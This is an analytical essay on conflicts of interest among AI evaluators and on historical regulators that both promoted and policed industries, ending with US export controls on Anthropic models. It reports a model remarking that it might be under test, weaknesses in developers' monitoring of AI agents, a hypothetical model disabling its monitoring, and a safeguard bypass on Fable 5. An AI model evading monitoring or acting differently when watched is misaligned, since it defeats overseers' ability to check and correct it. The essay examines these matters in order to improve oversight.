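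A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator that looks for deception in AI models, met this problem in January 2026 while testing Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's safety documentation, the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

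Plants in Gujarat presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator, which had the power to close them, to act on the auditors' reports. Making AI evaluations more honest would have a weaker effect if nobody could stop a developer from using a model that failed.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on donors, who include the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small amount by advising the EU's AI Office. In the six months to August it raised commitments of about $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*. But developers give it large amounts of free model use, and it cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

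Other evaluators may accept money from developers. OpenAI's outside testers have included METR and Apollo. The company said in November 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside testers, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. An evaluator paid on those terms might still worry about its next contract, so an assessment should disclose whether the evaluator accepted payment and how much of its income came from that developer.

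Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither needs a developer's fees to operate. But developers give them early access to models voluntarily, so a developer could decline to renew it.

Anthropic says evaluators must be independent and should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators, Faculty, is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, whose relationship with Anthropic raises doubts about whether Faculty meets that standard. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so it would survive the loss of Anthropic's business. The more serious problem is that Faculty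 could end up assessing safeguards its parent company helped develop.

### Personal and financial ties

METR began as a team inside a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

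METR replies that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, also explains that METR hires people who might otherwise work for developers because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of model training that few outsiders understand. This is a good reason to employ developers' former staff, but it does not make close friends impartial. METR could keep staff with close personal ties off the relevant assessments, and bar its evaluators from joining a developer for a year after assessing it.

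Some of METR's donors also have financial links to Anthropic. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. The list does not give amounts, and Tallinn and Schmidt may have since sold or donated their shares. These links don't show that any donor influenced METR's findings.

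In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that another early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to fund METR with Anthropic shares through the charitable organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim. It quotes Moskovitz's reply that his shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving denied that his organisation had received the shares. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but the marriage is relevant to METR's funding only if Coefficient Giving's money reaches METR. METR's public list names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete. METR could settle the question by publishing every large donation.

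Personal ties have evidently not stopped METR from reporting faults at the companies it evaluates. In March, after three weeks of testing, one of its staff reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's equivalent systems. These reports don't show whether METR softened its account of other faults. A second evaluator without such ties could help to find out by assessing the same model independently.

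### What became of the embedded evaluators

Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as the essay's most important concession.

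METR had narrower access before September. For a review in 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In both cases, METR depended heavily on what the companies chose to share.

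In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
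| Second | None named | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits even to METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for competitors, but will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Customers and lawyers have obvious reasons for confidentiality, but a company could abuse the legal exception by routing every discussion of an incident through its lawyers. METR should therefore report how often Anthropic uses the exception.

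Mowshowitz concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI is further behind. It had not presented a plan by mid-October, a month after Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and the three-week test of its monitoring was a one-time exercise rather than permanent access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while six people at a frontier developer would struggle just to read everything they could access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he calls the arrangement a pilot and says the number of evaluators should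 grow with the models' capabilities.

Bank examiners also have legal authority, which METR lacks. METR can expose a problem but cannot make Anthropic fix it, and Anthropic can ask it to leave. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's November proposal would address this by legally requiring embedded evaluators, whom the government would supply or license.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

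Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But on 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publications, two people told Reuters. Within days, Anthropic had become more flexible.

Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a contract,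 a developer that defined "confidential" broadly could block findings even without the right to approve reports.

The companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. If a report included the exact instructions that defeated a model's safeguards, attackers could use them before the developer had fixed the flaw. A developer may also worry that evaluators will carry its methods to a rival. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality meant to prevent this. METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work there even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Theft is another risk. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models this year, although METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

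Some of the protections under discussion would make evaluators less independent. One is to have the developer's employees watch evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from speaking openly. METR has asked for private interviews instead. Another is to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave each team dependent on a single company for access.

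Evaluators can usually report a dangerous finding without explaining how to reproduce it. They could write that a model evaded its monitoring in 3 per cent of runs, and give the method only to the developer and the government. A columnist in Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert should decide which details to withhold, and that the public version should record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. This is better than leaving the decision to the developer, which cannot easily separate danger to the public from embarrassment to itself. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic can redact only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, but no outsider can overrule Anthropic.

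The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how a developer can affect a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. It then redacted non-public information. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged weighing the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, a concern that can shape a report even when the evaluators have no fee to lose.

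More than 200 researchers have signed a letter that sets minimum conditions for evaluations, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation may matter more, because a developer could accept independent control of findings and still quietly stop inviting evaluators who criticize it.

### Three approaches in state law

Illinois and California have begun to move evaluation from private agreements into law. Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, while California will designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Designating these organisations was the central idea of California's SB 813. A second California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors instead.

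| Bill | Main tool | What it changes | What a developer could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A duty to hire an independent auditor | The developer can no longer skip the audit | Which qualifying auditor gets the work |
| SB 813 (California, as introduced in 2025) | State designation of private bodies that certify AI models | The state decides who may certify, and can remove a body that loses its independence | Which designated body it uses |
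| AB 1405 (California, as introduced in 2025) | A register of auditors and a way to report misconduct | Officials and the public can identify auditors and complain about them | Which registered auditor it hires |

SB 813 had the strongest control over who could be an outside evaluator, but its first version would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have made a certificate worth far more to developers than an ordinary report, so they would have had more reason to look for a lenient certifier, and the state would have needed to supervise certifiers more closely.

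Under a duty to hire, an approved list or a register, developers can still shop for lenient auditors, the practice that corrupted Gujarat's audits. How easily they can do so depends on how each law defines independence. The most useful clauses would bar auditors from selling other services to the developer, limit the share of their income that comes from the developer, prevent the developer from dismissing them over a finding, and impose a waiting period before their staff can work for the developer. Anthropic's leaked draft bill barred only fees that depended on the result, which would do little about any of these problems.

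### Following one finding to publication

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from assessing one developer's models and expects the work to continue for three more years. Shortly before a release, it finds that a new model disabled its monitoring in six of 200 test runs. The table shows what would happen to that finding under two systems, assuming that the central body in the second has the legal power to demand access.

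| Stage | The developer chooses and pays | A central body assigns and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The evaluator tells the developer | The evaluator tells the developer and the central body |
| Follow-up | It asks the developer for more time and records | The central body can extend the test and demand the records |
| Draft | The developer argues that six cases are too few to mention | The developer can make the same argument, but in a written reply that the central body keeps |
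| Redaction | The developer decides which details are confidential | A security expert decides, and the finding itself stays in |
| Publication | The report mentions "rare anomalies" | The report gives the rate of six in 200 and the developer's reply |
| Next contract | The developer can hire someone else | The central body makes the next assignment, whatever the report found |

A developer can get a weaker report without threatening anyone. If a frank report made the evaluator 30 percentage points more likely to lose its remaining $6 million of work, being frank would cost it $1.8 million on average. It would lose nothing by softening the report if nobody repeated the test.

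Under central assignment, an evaluator would not lose income by reporting frankly, and it could be given a financial reason to do so. Suppose the central body repeated half of all tests and withheld $2 million of future work from any evaluator that had concealed a finding. Another 200 runs would almost certainly reveal the problem, so softening the report would cost the evaluator about $1 million on average.

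The developer could still supply a safer version of the model for the second test, so the central body would have to verify that both teams had tested the version going on sale. Central payment also wouldn't help METR much, because it takes no fee and so has no income from the developer to lose. But METR could lose its access by reporting the six cases, and only a law requiring the developer to keep providing that access would protect it.

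## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated a technology

Letting a public body choose the evaluators removes the developer's conflict of interest, but the public body may have its own. Legislatures have often given a single agency a dual mandate, meaning a legal duty to both promote and regulate an industry. The United States did this with nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. Japan put its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

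### Why promotion tends to win

A dual mandate can distort an agency's work even if no company has captured the agency and its officials want what the legislature wants. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, reaches this conclusion by combining two results from the economics of delegation. People whose rewards depend on several tasks tend to neglect tasks that interfere with the others and tasks whose results are hard to measure. Safety regulation in a promotional agency has both problems, because it slows the projects the agency wants built and its main result, the prevention of accidents, is hard to measure.

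Suppose an agency oversees ten plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and a new rule would halve that chance. The probability of ten years without a major accident is about 90 per cent without the rule and 95 per cent with it. A legislator who sees no major accidents in ten years therefore learns almost nothing about whether the agency adopted the rule, but can easily count the plants that opened. If legislators set budgets based on what they can see, even officials who care about safety have a reason to work on permits first.

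An agency promoting an industry for the long term would also want safety, because a bad accident can ruin the industry. Promotion and safety conflict most in the short run, when safety rules are certain to cause delay and an accident is unlikely. An agency could look for better ways to measure safety, such as counting near misses, but Biber argues that old habits and the professional training of its staff often prevent this.

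### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would inhibit the industry's growth, according to *History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work.

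Some of the AEC's decisions suggest that promoting nuclear power affected its judgement. In 1965 its researchers updated an earlier estimate of the damage from a major reactor accident and found that larger reactors could do much more harm. The AEC did not release the work until 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency was barely applying a new law that required it to consider environmental damage. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work.

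The reform happened without a reactor disaster to force it. According to the NRC, critics had complained since the 1960s that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, and by 1974 supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate promotion from regulation. The 1973 oil embargo had also made energy research urgent. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a memo to President Ford, presented the reform bill alongside an order on a new Energy Resources Council. Ford signed the bill on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the NRC and a separate research agency opened the following January, and that the research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

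In March 1979, four years after the NRC took over regulation from the AEC, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation and air commerce while also regulating safety, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*. Criticism of this dual role grew after a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida on 11 May 1996, killing all 110 people on board.

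In February an FAA office had suggested making ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, qualify again for its operating certificate, but the airline kept flying. Because of the cost, the FAA had also declined to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold where the fire began. Accident investigators listed that decision among the causes of the crash. The decision does not prove that the promotional duty was to blame, since a regulator concerned only with safety would also have to consider what a rule costs.

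Congress responded in October with the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*. The resulting order of priorities, shown in the U.S. Code (2011), puts safety and security at the top and "encouraging and developing" civil aeronautics further down. Congress also made an even smaller change, inserting the words "safety of" before "air commerce" in the title of the section on promotion, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Air Commerce and Safety*. Biber quotes that section as it stood in 2000, when it still required the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

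The legislators who negotiated the act that reworded the FAA's mandate said they meant to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the agency's organisation or functions. Flying in the United States became much safer over the next decade, but the new wording is unlikely to be the reason, since so little changed inside the agency. It also did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. The case shows that a legislature may achieve little by rewriting an agency's mandate without changing its organisation.

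### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore areas to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's royalties. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982, partly to combine offshore work that had been split between two agencies. According to Carrigan's dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), the two agencies had coordinated badly, and one of them, a scientific agency, had collected royalties so poorly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year.

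By the 2000s, some staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) were too close to the industry. Carrigan summarises official investigations which found that employees in a Louisiana inspection office accepted meals and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies, and that staff in a royalty programme took gifts. Some scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when their studies found environmental risks. The agency began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but the resulting standard became compulsory only after the MMS ceased to exist.

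On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). A month after the spill began, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) split up, arguing that its three missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) blamed the MMS for failing to restrain BP, the company that leased the rig.

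Carrigan doubts that the dual mandate explains much of this failure. The royalty collectors worked in a different state from the safety regulators, used different computer systems, and had little influence on the regulators' work. Leasing and safety were much more closely connected, but Congress and successive presidents were pushing the whole agency towards more drilling. Safety regulation was a primary focus of more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years, but an important subject of only one in the next 15. A 2006 law gave the MMS one year to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* likewise argues that the MMS did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits.

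A separate safety regulator would have faced the same politicians, so separation alone might not have prevented the spill. It could still have helped, because the head of a safety agency has good reason to complain publicly about a thin inspection budget, while an official who must also meet leasing targets has reason to keep quiet. The record also fits Biber's theory. Offshore spills were at historically low levels until 2010, so legislators saw little sign that anything was wrong.

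### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials could rotate between regulatory and promotional jobs, so a strict regulator might later work for the people whose projects he had delayed.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power there. The regulators did not make TEPCO fix the problem. The commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

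Carrigan recounts that within five months the government announced a new safety agency under the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission that opened in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five members with Parliament's consent.

The new authority wrote stricter standards and required every reactor to meet them before restarting. Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. That November the authority rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Such a refusal would have been much harder for officials inside the industry ministry. But Fukushima also turned the public against nuclear power and prompted lawsuits, so the new structure is only part of the reason so few reactors have restarted.

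### Testing the case for separation

Carrigan compared 144 American federal agencies using the White House budget office's scores, given between 2002 and 2008, for how well federal programmes achieved their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for the rest. The gap was still about 9.5 points after he adjusted for the agencies' funding and either their political leanings or their parent departments.

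This supports the suspicion that mixed agencies perform worse, but not the usual explanation that their other work crowds out regulation. If it did, they should have scored lower on their regulatory programmes than on their other programmes, but they averaged 49.0 on the regulatory ones and 48.2 on the rest. Biber's theory could still be right if the scores missed the safety work that is hardest to measure.

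Carrigan's test also covers more than dual mandates, because it counted an agency as mixed if it regulated one thing and, for example, gave grants for something unrelated. In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, he argues that the conflict arises in agencies whose staff must both support and restrain the same people or companies. An agency that promotes the industry it regulates fits that description much more closely than one that merely has two jobs.

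Separation also has drawbacks. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2017) uses a model to show that one agency can do better than two when the tasks depend on each other. Offshore, for example, the people who decide where companies may drill and the people who check the wells need much of the same information. Salazar's own plan called for "close program coordination" between the new offices. Lee (2019) adds that an agency told to put one core mission first will attend selectively to its duties.

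Congress accepted a similar argument about the Federal Reserve. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said monetary policy had distracted the Fed from supervising banks, and they wanted to take that job away from it. Its defenders replied that examining banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy and to lend in an emergency. Congress left supervision with the Fed, created a vice chairman for supervision to give it more weight, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

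Lawmakers can also check a promotional agency without splitting it. Biber describes laws that let a second agency comment on or block the first one's decisions. For instance, American agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about projects that could wipe out an endangered species. Advice takes few resources to provide but is easy to ignore. The power to block decisions is more effective, though it leads to more lawsuits.

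### Complaints that the NRC is too lenient and too strict

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had no duty to promote nuclear power since 1975, yet critics have accused it of favouring the industry. In 2001 its staff prepared an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but then let the owner run it until February 2002. Workers soon found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

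Others think the NRC has stifled the industry. According to Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, many observers regard the abolition of the AEC as a turning point in the development of nuclear power. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. But there are other possible causes for the industry's slow growth. Electricity demand grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors. The two reactors Trump counted, at Vogtle in Georgia, received their licences in 2012, and their construction then ran years late.

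Complaints that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is too lenient and that it is too strict can both be true. It may be lenient with an existing plant because the owner can say exactly what a shutdown would cost, and strict with a new design because its future customers do not yet know that they have lost anything. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power gets the blame for an accident at a reactor it approved, but not for pollution from a coal plant that stayed open because the regulator rejected a reactor. Separating regulation from promotion therefore removes a bias toward approval but can create a bias toward rejection.

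Congress tried to correct for this in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In January 2025 the commission adopted a mission that includes "enabling" the safe use of the technology. Trump's order then set an 18-month limit for deciding on applications to build and operate new reactors. During a later lapse in federal funding, a notice on the NRC's website listed work under the order among the few activities that would continue, along with critical safety functions.

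These changes do not restore the AEC's dual mandate, because promotion is still the Department of Energy's job. Deadlines are a reasonable response to reviews that drag on without improving safety. But they make speed easy to measure while safety remains as hard to measure as before, and Biber expects safety to suffer under those conditions. A few years without an accident would not show that the NRC had kept this from happening.

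### What the four cases can show

People study these agencies because the agencies failed or faced fierce criticism, which may make dual mandates look more dangerous than they are. If four of 20 agencies with dual mandates and four of 20 without them presided over disasters, investigators would blame conflicting duties for the first four disasters and something else for the other four. Anyone who read only the first four reports would conclude that dual mandates cause disasters, although the rate would be one in five for both groups.

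The AEC's unpublished accident estimate and the Japanese regulators' inaction on tsunamis are stronger evidence that promotion may interfere with particular decisions than the fact that an accident followed. But the cases cannot show how often dual mandates do harm, or how much separating the two roles improves safety. Carrigan did not choose agencies for their failures, but he measured whether they met their goals, not how many accidents they prevented. To settle the matter, researchers would need to track near misses under the same regulator for years before and after a split.

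### A checklist for public bodies

The five items below are a starting point for assessing a public body, including one of today's AI institutes. The cases suggest that what the body has done matters as well as what the law allows it to do.

| What to check | Warning sign | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | The law tells the body to help the companies it restrains, and does not say which duty comes first | Congress put safety first at the FAA in 1996 but kept a duty to encourage aviation |
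| Budget source | Its income rises when the industry grows or when it approves more projects | Congress let the MMS fund part of its budget from oil leases, but capped the amount in advance, which limited the incentive |
| Appointing authority | A minister or president who wants the industry to grow can appoint and dismiss its leaders | Japan's old regulator answered to the industry ministry, and Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025 |
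| Performance measures | It reports how many approvals it gave and how fast, but not near misses or faults found | Low spill numbers hid the danger offshore before 2010 |
| Power to stop a project | It has no such power, needs a promoter's consent to use it, or has never used it against an important company | Japan's new authority refused a restart at Tsuruga, while the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running |

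A regulator's strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate legal mandate and can shut down a reactor, but a president who wants more reactors can still pressure it through deadlines and dismissals. A body without the power to stop anything can still publish useful findings if its leaders can safely annoy the government that appointed them.

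## Governments that promote AI while negotiating its safety rules

A government can give its AI institute a sound legal mandate and still ignore its findings because it wants the industry to grow. The United States and China are home to the leading developers, the European Union has the most demanding law on frontier models, and Britain set up the first state institute to test them. All four also spend public money to accelerate AI.

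### How a government acquires a stake

| Source of the stake | Why the government gains from AI progress | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Results justify the money already spent | The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, begun in 2025, to build AI for science |
| Infrastructure | Subsidised data centres lose value if companies train fewer models | The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" |
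| Procurement | Agencies come to rely on a supplier | Britain's 2025 agreement with OpenAI on public services |
| Military use | A limit on a model also limits the armed forces | Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Tax revenue | Higher profits bring in more tax | The 21 per cent US federal tax on corporate profits |
| Share ownership | The public holding rises with the company's value | The US government's 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel |
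| Rivalry | Caution at home may let another state take the lead | The US and China |

A government can even profit from relaxing its own export controls. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. Under those terms, the government loses revenue when it blocks a sale for security reasons.

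Rivalry is probably the strongest of these influences, because a government can replace lost tax revenue by taxing another industry, but it can't regain a military lead by spending money.

A government also has more reason for caution than a developer's shareholders, because it has to deal with all the damage a disaster does to the country. But its leaders serve limited terms and would lose no votes over harm to people abroad. If the risk of an AI disaster were 1 per cent a year, a president with four years left would have a 96 per cent chance of leaving office before one happened.

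### American policy before June 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Most of its more than 90 measures promote the industry, for example through faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, so a state with strict rules could lose funding. The plan calls for research into how to understand and control models, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, but it puts no new safety duties on developers.

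The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does the testing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, he also tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore both measures how dangerous American models are and represents the United States against foreign rules for them. In his announcement, Lutnick did not say which job takes priority.

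In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones and were easier to hijack. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI "dominates". The findings may well be right, and CAISI tests American models too. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that same month that CAISI and its British counterpart had found security flaws in their systems, which the companies then fixed. But the government publicized the flaws in DeepSeek's models itself, while leaving the American companies to disclose their own.

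Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary review of new models, combined promotion and security in its title, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Ten days later, the government used its power against a company that had not satisfied it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

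On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

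The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law let officials act within days, but it fit the problem poorly because it governs which foreigners may receive a technology, and a flaw in a model's safeguards is just as useful to American criminals.

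The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that led to the export control order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports both versions, mostly from unnamed sources.

| Question | Officials and people on their side | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | It opened up the stronger model's full cyber abilities | It exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find |
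| Did Anthropic take the warning seriously? | No, it brushed off the first concerns | It got no details at first, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes |
| Could officials reach its leaders? | Not Amodei, who they were told was at a wellness retreat | Yes, within 15 minutes, and there was no retreat |

Anthropic later tested how serious the flaw was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, China already had whatever the order kept from it. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but anyone with the Amazon report can repeat them. The company also says that CAISI's researchers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong, though a statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence.

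On 26 June the department let a small group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it removed the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that, according to a letter from Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

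These promises bind Anthropic more tightly than most voluntary commitments, because an agency can punish a breach immediately. But the agency also decides what counts as a breach, and affected customers had no chance to see the evidence or raise objections. Anthropic complained that the order did not come from a transparent process based on technical facts.

Anthropic also offered the government more early access, staff to work alongside its testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The computing power would help an agency that is short of it, but the agency would then be using equipment that a company it tests could take away.

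Officials described the outcome as a success for American AI as well as for security. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "approve Fable 5" and strengthen American leadership, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The new filter is enough to justify lifting the controls, but an official who counts each approval as a national achievement will find it harder to refuse the next request.

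The government may also have had a grievance against Anthropic. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. However, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in the same month because the government asked it to. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, although they gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

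The June episode is good evidence that a government eager to win the AI race will sometimes stop one of its own leading companies. But officials did not publish a standard that the next developer could follow, so the episode gives little reason to expect the government to do this consistently.

### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the administration had moved towards what Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a light regulatory approach. On 4 October, five days after signing the White House Accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He has ordered agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence". The force's mission is to keep America leading the world in the technology and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to his announcement in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton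 As AI Czar* (2026).

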